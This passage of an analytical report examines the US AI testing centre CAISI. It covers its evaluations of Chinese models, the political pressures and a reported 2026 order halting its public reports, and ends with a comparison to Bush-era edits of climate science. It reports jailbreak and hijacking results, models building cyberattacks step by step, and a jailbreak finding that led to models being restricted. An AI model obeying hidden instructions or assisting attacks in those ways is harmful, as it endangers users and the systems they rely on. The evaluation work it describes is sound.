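The announcement gives the censorship result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how common the problem was. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that 5% of DeepSeek's answers in English and 12% in Chinese followed the party's line, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. "Four times as many" is accurate for the Chinese answers, but it could lead a reader to think that most of the model's answers are propaganda. The jailbreaking result doesn't have this problem because a rate of 94% is bad regardless of how other models performed.

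The test also covered only one government's claims, so a model that repeated falsehoods from Washington or Moscow would have passed. That scope may be reasonable for an agency whose remit is foreign influence from adversaries, but it means the American models' low scores do not show that they are politically neutral.

The cost finding depended on which models CAISI compared. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the claim was based on only one American model, GPT-5-mini, which did similar work for 35% less on average. CAISI had matched the models by performance, not size, which is sensible for a buyer who cares about results. When CAISI repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models, DeepSeek's model was usually cheaper.

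NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That was the month DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, so the count started from a low base.

A more technical difficulty is how CAISI runs the models. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI said it had downloaded the Chinese models and run them on its own servers, but had tested the American models' safeguards through their developers' services, with the companies' additional filters switched on. It warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security. The comparison is fair for a business that plans to download the model, but it may be unfair to a company like Z.ai if that company adds filters to the service it sells.

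CAISI has answered one likely criticism, that it could pick benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly. DeepSeek's own tests put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. This answer is good but incomplete, because CAISI singled out three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's figures suggested, and two of those are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun them.

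### Whether the pressure ran towards alarm

Before CAISI tested DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the CCP had already concluded in its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the company was "a profound threat to our nation's security". A finding that DeepSeek was harmless would therefore have been awkward for CAISI.

But Lutnick wanted to hear that Chinese models were both weak and dangerous, and for a safety tester these messages conflict, because a model that is bad at hacking is less of a threat. If CAISI found that a freely available Chinese model could break into company networks, it would raise an alarm but also undermine the claim of American dominance. Political pressure could therefore lead CAISI to exaggerate how easily a Chinese model can be misused and understate what it can do.

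CAISI's 2026 evaluations do not consistently favour either message. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and NIST listed this as a key finding. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably more robust than other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build attacks step by step in ExploitBench. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but more than American ones. CAISI reasonably called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

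NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed well below the best American ones. On the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help once it had a foothold, and they repeated UK AISI's caveat that the simulated network had no defenders. UK AISI's involvement makes it less likely that American politics shaped the text.

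Other institutes have also tested some of the same models. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. Japan's AI safety institute ran ExploitBench on three models that CAISI had also tested, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

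| Model | CAISI's ExploitBench score | Japanese institute's score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | About 61% | 52.1% |

CAISI and the Japanese institute gave GLM-5.2 almost the same score. CAISI scored Opus 4.8 higher, possibly because it tested the model with Anthropic's outer safeguards disabled. For GLM-5.3, CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best result, while the Japanese testers gave it one. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was also higher than the roughly 54% that Z.ai, its developer, had published. An institute trying to show that Chinese AI was far behind would probably not have scored a Chinese model higher than its developer did.

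The more generous method is enough to explain that score, though the score could instead suggest a wish to alarm. Z.ai was alarmed too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

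A low score alone does not reveal a tester's motives, as the Japanese institute's first attempt at testing GLM-5.3 shows. The model initially scored only 3.8%, far below the older GLM-5.2. When staff checked the logs, they found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its work to the scoring tool. They changed three settings, mainly affecting how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and the score rose to 52.1%. They published both figures. A less careful tester could have released the first one in good faith and told the public that a dangerous model was nearly harmless, and a tester who wanted a low score could have done the same by deliberately not checking the logs.

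Politics clearly influenced which models CAISI wrote about and how Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results, but the other institutes' figures give little reason to think it influenced the cyber scores. Nobody outside CAISI has checked the hijacking and censorship results in the same way, and CAISI built its current hijacking test and keeps it private.

### The missing censorship results

The administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to test Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". CAISI published such results in September and December 2025 but stopped in 2026. The December evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the September ones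 because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

| Evaluation | Capabilities | Cost | Hijacking or safeguards | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Yes, for cyber | No |

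Of the three omissions, the one in the GLM-5.2 evaluation is the hardest to explain. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's launch, before Moonshot had released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited what the institutes could test. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation left out security as well as censorship, so CAISI may have just wanted a short report on capabilities. But CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was 21 pages long and had separate chapters on overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards. It included nothing on censorship, although CAISI already had the questions and a method for scoring the answers.

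The GLM-5.2 report also changed after its official completion. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, the date on its cover, and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it on the day of its release. Updating that figure is harmless, but there was also time to make larger changes, such as removing a chapter, and only a copy from 8 July could show whether anyone did.

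On 13 August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that had attacked DeepSeek, wrote to Lutnick about the missing results, in effect asking the Republican administration to carry out its own plan (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship, and called this "a critical gap". He also asked why the White House had removed two heads of CAISI and why CAISI had been prevented from publishing assessments, and requested answers by 1 September.

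Khanna connected the gap to CAISI's lack of a permanent director, and a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), made the connection more explicit. The dates don't fit this explanation well. By his own account, Chris Fall became director in April and resigned in July, so CAISI had a director when it published the V4 Pro evaluation and for most or all of its work on GLM-5.2. The administration's June 2026 order to stop publishing assessments cannot explain the omission from the V4 Pro evaluation either, because that evaluation came out in May.

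Staff may have dropped the censorship tests to save time, or because they saw little use in them, since cyber risk had become more urgent and Kimi K2 Thinking had been fairly open in English. The administration had also told NIST to take misinformation out of its risk framework, which could have made any test of political truthfulness seem risky. Or someone senior may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, though that is a guess. If CAISI did run the tests, leaving out the results would have hidden good news about Chinese AI if the newer models did well, or protected Chinese companies from criticism if they did badly.

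The change did not openly narrow the remit, as Kyle's decision on bias had. In November 2026 NIST still listed "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among what the institute would assess, so anyone who relied on that list would have expected censorship results.

Khanna assumed that CAISI had findings to publish when he wrote of its "refusal to publish findings". He asked in his letter whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, but not whether it had already run those tests on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. An answer to the second question would show whether anyone withheld a result.

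## The 2026 order to stop publishing and the changes of director

In the same letter, Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why a web page about CAISI's testing agreements had disappeared. The deletion, the two changes of director and the reported order to stop publishing all came within about three months in 2026. The order bears most directly on what the public learns about AI risk, but most accounts of it trace to one newspaper story with unnamed sources. CAISI released another assessment less than six weeks after the story.

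| 2026 | Event | Who described it | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Commerce Department drops Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days and picks Chris Fall | Unnamed department officials; press reports | The department wanted to go in a different direction |
| 5–11 May | CAISI announces three testing agreements, and the page then disappears | CAISI; reporters who checked the site | None for the deletion |
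| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The published order | Innovation and security |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to pause its public model reports | Unnamed sources | None |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Five senators, in a public letter | A national security concern, undisclosed at first |
| 20 July | Fall resigns | Two named spokespeople | None, though an unnamed official said the job was always temporary |
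| Autumn | Someone asks the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials | None |

### Collin Burns's four days

Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the official version of his departure. An unnamed Commerce Department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department instead chose Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

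The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's summary, that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared it a supply chain risk. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model at the time.

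The Post's explanation is more convincing. Burns's career was public knowledge when the department picked him, and the department gave no professional reason for changing its mind. There is no sign that it raised the reasonable objection that a man fresh from Anthropic should not supervise tests of Anthropic's models. A past job at an AI company evidently did not disqualify someone by itself, since Transformer noted in July that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models follow human intentions, was still CAISI's head of AI safety.

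Four days is too short to publish or suppress much. If the removal affected any findings, it did so by showing the remaining staff that someone could lose their job over a link with the wrong company.

### The deleted announcement

On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. By the afternoon of 11 May, the announcement page showed only an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House responded when asked why. CAISI staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

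The page disappeared during a fight over which part of the government should test AI models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role. One of their anonymous sources called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. According to Lawfare, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, had proposed a new testing centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

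Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if they had to deal with spies, and that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon. The Next Web also described a third faction, aides close to the technology industry, who thought any regulation could slow American companies down.

In the announcement, CAISI had described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The fight between offices is a plausible reason for the deletion, because that description would have been awkward for anyone trying to move that role elsewhere. Or someone may have decided that the public should not read about classified testing. The deletion hid very little, since the press had already covered the agreements, the page contained no test results, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing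 frontier models.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409*, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (2026). It set up a voluntary framework in which developers give agencies and selected private "trusted partners" access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the NSA had the central role. The NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

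The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, ended up with a much smaller role than the May draft had offered. The law firm A&O Shearman listed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, as the designers of the framework. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, who would act through the director of NIST. CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit, was two levels below the secretary.

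The agencies also had to build a "classified benchmarking process", a set of tests that measure how good models are at cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for both the tests and the framework. The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers.

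There are good reasons to classify some of this. A test built around unpatched software flaws would guide attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. But the secret benchmarks cover cyber abilities, and CAISI also tests whether a model answers dangerous biology questions or obeys instructions hidden in an email. There is less reason to keep a summary of the biology and email results secret.

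The administration also kept the framework secret. CBS News (2026) reported that officials finalised it in August but that the White House had not released it by 10 September. Records later obtained through a lawsuit revealed only part of it. Cooley contrasted the order with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for sorting systems by risk. Without such criteria, outsiders can't work out which models the government should have tested, so they can't tell when a report is missing.

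### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

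No text of the instruction is public. Nobody outside the government knows whether it was a formal order, whether it covered every model or only American ones, or whether it had an end date.

The Journal linked the order to growing fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A pause makes some sense on those grounds, because the NSA was about to design its secret tests and a CAISI report might have revealed what they would measure. But UK AISI had already published detailed results on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, so the American pause could not keep the main facts from an adversary.

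There is more evidence for a struggle between offices. Cairncross had proposed a competing test centre in May, the order then gave the leading role to other agencies, and within a week he was reportedly helping to silence CAISI. The Journal called the order a win for him and for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and reported that some officials thought it assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. An office that can't publish will find it harder to persuade Congress and the companies that they need it. The two men did not stay allies for long. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that by mid-June Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

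These two explanations overlap, because the argument for moving AI testing to the intelligence agencies also rested on national security. Cairncross could have both believed that public reports were dangerous and wanted a rival office to stop issuing them.

Burns probably lost his job because of hostility to Anthropic, but that hostility is a poor explanation for the pause. Officials who wanted to hurt the company could have published everything CAISI knew about the dangers of Mythos.

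Officials may have wanted to control bad news, but so far this explanation has less support than the rivalry between offices. A government report that a leading American model was dangerous would alarm voters and irritate an industry that the administration was promoting. However, no source has identified a damaging report that CAISI was about to release. OpenAI, whose models might have featured in such a report, had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.

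### What stopped and what continued

NIST has released three assessments of Chinese models since the reported instruction: GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 by the end of October. It has also issued its guidance on handling incidents, and its draft on "SI-Driven Uplift" is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran on 8 November was therefore too broad in its opening statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

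CAISI's assessments of Chinese models became more frequent, and their publication dates show no sign that a pause was ordered in June. The second assessment came out 73 days after the first, and the third 140 days after that. The GLM-5.2 assessment followed 77 days later, and the Kimi K3 assessment six days after that.

Results on Chinese censorship and reports devoted to American models are missing, but both gaps predate the June instruction. The last report devoted to an American model dates from December 2024, and the censorship results were already missing in May 2026. The instruction may still have prevented a new report on an American model in a summer when Anthropic and OpenAI had models that worried the government.

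The Associated Press was more accurate later in its story, where it reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. Khanna's August letter had raised both the blocked reports and the missing censorship results, and the AP may have merged the two into one general halt to publishing.

Whatever the instruction said, some alarming figures about American AI were still published, because the centre's publications still include American models for comparison. CAISI named Mythos Preview in its GLM-5.2 assessment, but a week later the text of the American and British institutes' Kimi K3 assessment referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

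It is unclear why NIST was able to release the GLM-5.2 assessment in mid-July. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the executive order, and officials did not finish the testing framework until August. Either the instruction never applied to Chinese models, officials made an exception for them, or they ended the pause early without saying so. The first two possibilities fit the later record best, because reports on Chinese models resumed and reports on American ones did not appear.

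If that reading is right, the order led CAISI to publish selectively according to the developer's nationality. It would be a mild case, because CAISI had favoured Chinese subjects since it was renamed in 2025. But before June, CAISI's managers could have chosen not to publish reports on American models, or the companies could have set that condition. After an instruction from the White House, staff who wanted to publish such a report may have had no way to do so.

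### Senator Budd's request

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, complained about the pause in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

He supported the NSA's new role, praised its expertise, and did not accuse anyone of hiding bad news. He argued on practical grounds that published findings give other researchers work to build on and help businesses avoid unsafe products. When Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter on 30 June, it argued that more research from CAISI would help American developers of models and benchmarks compete.

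The examples of useful work in Budd's letter were CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek. Three weeks later, CAISI published its assessment of another Chinese company's model. The letter may have helped, though there is no public evidence that it did. Because the letter emphasized China, officials could easily satisfy Budd without releasing anything about American companies.

### Anthropic's models go offline

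On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The order is hard to reconcile with an effort to play down AI risk.

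Five Democratic senators described the sequence of events in a letter to the administration, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The department at first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which turned out to be what the senators called "a narrow jailbreak finding". It restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

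Axios reported that Amazon had taken safety concerns about Anthropic to Bessent. A White House official told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that "we never wanted this to happen" and that the government's hands were tied.

Bad relations with Anthropic may have made the response harsher. The same story described personality clashes between the company and officials, although the White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. But OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

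The Trump administration believed at least one alarming finding and within days forced two of the best frontier models offline, at considerable cost to an American company. Officials who wanted Americans to think that frontier models were harmless would hardly have done that. This counts heavily against the simplest explanation, that the administration silenced CAISI because it did not want to hear about AI risk.

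The administration kept control of the evidence. It restricted the models without first explaining why and negotiated their return in private. The senators accepted that officials might have been responding to real dangers and objected mainly to a process they called "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". The June restrictions and the reported pause in publication are consistent with each other, because a government can take AI risk seriously and still prefer that the public not see the findings.

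CAISI took part in the response but did not lead it. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick, his superior, dealt with foreign governments at the G7 summit. The Commerce Department's teams led the technical discussions, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) also lists Cairncross, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA among the participants. One source told Axios that a single technical problem would normally involve far fewer agencies.

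The episode could make officials more nervous about the next alarming result and give them a new reason to keep it quiet. The senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI developer under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension, and they warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice.

### Chris Fall's resignation

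Fall's departure on 20 July is better sourced than most of the year's events because two Commerce Department spokespeople, Benno Kass and Kristen Eichamer, discussed it with Axios under their own names. The department gave no reason for the departure, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in the April statement that Mitchell quoted, a department spokesman presented Fall as CAISI's next director and praised his scientific leadership without saying the appointment was temporary.

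Khanna wrote that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Axios, Quartz and MeriTalk all describe Fall's departure as a resignation, and none connects it with the pause in publication. His departure came six weeks after the Journal's story, so he may have been unhappy about losing control of his office's reports, but that is a guess from the timing.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department said it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks, but there was still none nearly 16 weeks later. Raman has more authority than a CAISI director would, and he could use it to defend a report that someone in the White House disliked, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

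### An informal line to the White House

Two former government officials with knowledge of the conversations told the Associated Press that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The story does not name the office, and the two former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Reuters had reported in October that officials from the testing agency would move to the White House, which makes the claim more credible.

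The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which he had announced in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It also said the president had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

An informal arrangement is harder to scrutinise than an official transfer. If Trump moved the centre into the White House by order, the order would specify who supervised the centre, and Congress could ask the supervisor about a delayed report. With an informal request, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House office sees drafts or can object to them, or even whether the staff agreed to the arrangement.

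Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry, but there is no documented case of anyone altering a finding. The two former officials described a reporting line but did not say that a report had been changed. Budd, Khanna and the five Democratic senators between them complained about leadership, secrecy, missing results and blocked publication, but none alleged that an official had rewritten a finding. Khanna and the senators belong to the opposing party, so they would have had good reason to mention any rewriting they knew about. But they have not seen the centre's drafts, so the absence of such an allegation is only moderate evidence that no rewriting took place.

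Others argue that closer ties with the White House could help the centre. Its tests had little influence on the June restrictions, and might have had more if the centre had had direct access to the president's advisers. Britain's institute has gained influence from its closeness to the prime minister, and has continued to publish unflattering reports on American models. The American centre would be close to the White House but would not regularly publish its findings, so the public would be less likely to notice if advisers began to shape them.

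White House backing might also bring money. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's figure of $15 million for 2026 is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Both outlets' comparisons with UK AISI imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

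The American centre, already much smaller than UK AISI, has lost staff as well as directors. Its remaining experts are highly regarded in Washington, but the team is small and has to brief the White House, advise the agencies running the new framework and test each new model, so it has little time to write for the public.

OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the centre, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would provide some. A president who wanted a stronger centre could support those efforts. He could also make the money depend on whether the centre's work pleased him, and an office with no permanent director would find it hard to resist.

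## Edits to US government climate science, 2001–2008

Investigators found drafts in which officials under President George W. Bush had altered the findings of government climate scientists. White House officials reworded scientists' reports, and NASA press officers reworded or held back announcements of research. Most of the known edits replaced a strong true statement with a weaker true one, so each change was easy to defend on its own. No draft showing similar changes to the findings of US government AI evaluators has come to light.

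### A few words at a time

Philip Cooney became chief of staff of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House's environmental office, in 2001. A lawyer, he had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, most recently as leader of its climate team. In 2002 and 2003 he and a colleague, the climate scientist Bryan Hannegan, marked up drafts of the Strategic Plan for the Climate Change Science Program, which was to guide federal research. Cooney also edited an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report on the state of the country's environment.

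The wording below comes from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007).

| Document | Before | After Cooney's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Plan, October 2002 | "Warming temperatures will also affect Arctic land areas" | "Warming temperatures may also affect Arctic land areas" |
| Strategic Plan, October 2002 | Models "have demonstrated" that the past century's changes "are consistent with" a significant human contribution | Models "have indicated" that the changes "are likely consistent with" one |
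| EPA report, April 2003 | Greenhouse gases are accumulating "as a result of human activities", causing temperatures to rise | "Some activities emit greenhouse gases" that "may affect" the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation |

The first edit did not make the sentence false, because anything that will happen also may happen. But "may" can describe a remote possibility or a near certainty, and a reader can't tell which the writer means. Even before the edit, the scientists had claimed only that a warmer climate would affect Arctic land in some way.

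In the second example, "consistent with" was already cautious. Scientists use it when observations match a model's results, without claiming to have ruled out every other explanation. By adding "likely", Cooney cast doubt on the match itself, which modellers can check, and "indicated" made the result sound even more provisional.

The third edit did the most damage. The EPA had quoted the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, on what was happening to the climate. Cooney replaced the quotation with a general description of how some gases can behave, which was correct but did not say that any warming had been measured.

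Cooney's office also changed "severe" impacts to "significant (positive or negative)" impacts in a passage about sudden environmental change. It cut five references to information that would be relevant to policy or decisions, commenting that the "payoff is improved understanding, not enabling of actions".

### What the count of edits means

The committee counted at least 181 proposed edits to the Strategic Plan that exaggerated or emphasised uncertainty, and at least 113 more that played down the human role in warming. The edits were proposed over four rounds of comments, and not all of them appeared in the published plan, where the committee found "dozens" of each kind.

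More of the edits survived in *Our Changing Planet*, the programme's annual report to Congress. The programme's director, James Mahoney, and a colleague told Cooney in November 2002 that they had accepted about 80% of his office's roughly 110 revisions. They objected to some of the others, including his statement that better climate models could "in the long run" provide information on possible damage to ecosystems. They replied that research was already doing so, but "in the long run" still appeared in the final text.

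The committee approved its findings on a party-line vote, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007). Its senior Republican, Tom Davis, had helped to start the investigation but rejected the result. In *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report*, Davis (2007) complained that the Democrats had not asked an independent scientist to review each edit or questioned Cooney about each one. This is a fair criticism of the count, because deciding whether a change exaggerates uncertainty takes judgement. The committee also gave no figure for edits that made the science sound more certain. Even so, ordinary editing would be unlikely to produce almost 300 changes that all made global warming seem more doubtful or less of a human responsibility.

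### Two missing sections

Some of the disputed text never reached the public. Cooney sent his changes to the EPA report with a note that read "These changes must be made", and the White House budget office told the agency it could make no further changes. The head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, dropped the climate section. Her staff had given her two other options: accept the edits and face "severe criticism from the science and environmental community", or keep negotiating and risk antagonising the White House.

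Cooney's superior, James Connaughton, testified that Whitman had decided to withhold the finding, and that her decision was a good one because readers could turn to the much longer Strategic Plan instead. But her agency withheld the finding because the attempt to rewrite it had left her to choose between publishing a text that her staff thought misrepresented the science and fighting the White House.

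The EPA also dropped the climate section from its annual air quality report. In August 2002 Cooney told colleagues he would ask why the subject was in the report at all. The next day he wrote that the agency had agreed to leave the section out, partly because it had covered the subject elsewhere. The committee called this a veto, though Cooney had described it as an agreement. A report on air pollution doesn't have to cover the climate, but an earlier edition had done so.

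### The officials' defence

Davis argued that Cooney had taken part in an ordinary review in which nearly thirty agencies commented on drafts, and that policymakers are supposed to keep an administration's message consistent. Mahoney, who had a doctorate in meteorology, had the final say over the research programme's reports and rejected some of the edits. Cooney testified that he had relied on a 2001 National Academy of Sciences report. Davis also defended the change from "will" to "may" as accurate, because nobody could prove what would happen.

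These reports were supposed to tell Congress and the public what scientists knew, so the argument about coordination is weaker than it would be for policy documents. A president who decides against limiting emissions may expect officials to explain that decision consistently, but a government can reject a policy without changing its account of the evidence. In comments that the Government Accountability Project (2007) reproduced, Rick Piltz, a former senior associate in the research programme, similarly replied that the White House had been doing more than organising "a coherent policy message".

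Mahoney had real authority, but Cooney expected to prevail. Just before the Strategic Plan came out, Cooney, who worked at CEQ, asked Mahoney for some way of "assuring me that CEQ's comments were accepted", because otherwise he would have to reread more than 330 pages. Mahoney's approval shows that a scientist found the final wording acceptable, but not that he would have chosen it.

The Academy's report gave grounds for some of Cooney's caution. The Academy's scientists had written that recent changes were "likely mostly due to human activities", but that natural variability might also account for a significant part. They had called the science of climate's effects on health "in its infancy", a phrase Cooney cited to explain why he cut passages about disease.

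His treatment of the EPA report is much harder to reconcile with the defence that he wanted only to reflect the Academy's view. He deleted the Academy's main finding and added a reference to a paper by the astronomers Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, which the American Petroleum Institute had helped to fund. In a memo to the vice-president's office, he described the paper as "a counterbalance" to the Academy and the UN climate panel, which both held that the 20th century was the warmest in a thousand years.

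Other officials were open about their reasons. A budget official warned Cooney that the EPA's climate section contained little new information but would probably "generate negative press coverage". In August 2003, when the EPA was preparing to refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, White House reviewers called quotations from the Academy "extremely harmful to the legal case being made". The comment shows that the reviewers knew what the Academy had concluded and saw it as an obstacle, although the document was a legal argument, and lawyers can reasonably leave unhelpful material out of one.

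### How NASA cleared its announcements

NASA's researchers could publish in scientific journals without asking the press office. Announcements for the public went through a longer process, described in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008):

1. A scientist sent a draft to the press office at their research centre, which worked with them to make it clear and accurate.
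2. Local officials and scientists approved it.
3. A press officer at headquarters reviewed it and asked headquarters scientists to check the facts.
4. The headquarters press desk edited the style and released it.

From autumn 2004 to early 2006, climate announcements also had to be delivered by hand to Dean Acosta, a political appointee and deputy head of the headquarters press office. He and Glenn Mahone, who headed the office until April 2005, said they sent advance copies to the White House for information, not approval.

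In 2005, George Deutsch, a junior appointee in the same office, used a method much like Cooney's on an announcement about shrinking Arctic sea ice. According to the scientist concerned, Deutsch added phrases such as "but this is not certain" after each paragraph containing a scientific statement. Other scientists got most of the changes reversed, but by then NASA had missed its deadline, so it posted the story on its website, where journalists were less likely to notice it.

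An editor can also soften a result by changing the comparison. A NASA scientist found that the 2005 ozone hole over Antarctica was the fifth largest on record, but the press office announced that it was "smaller than in previous years". Investigators called this technically correct, since some earlier holes had been larger. Reporters then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking, although he had not found that it was.

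The press office sometimes delayed an announcement without changing its content. Mahone postponed a news conference about air pollution measurements from October 2004 until after that year's presidential election, according to three people on the call. He let a Dutch partner go ahead with its own publicity because the American media were unlikely to cover it.

### Hansen and the radio interview

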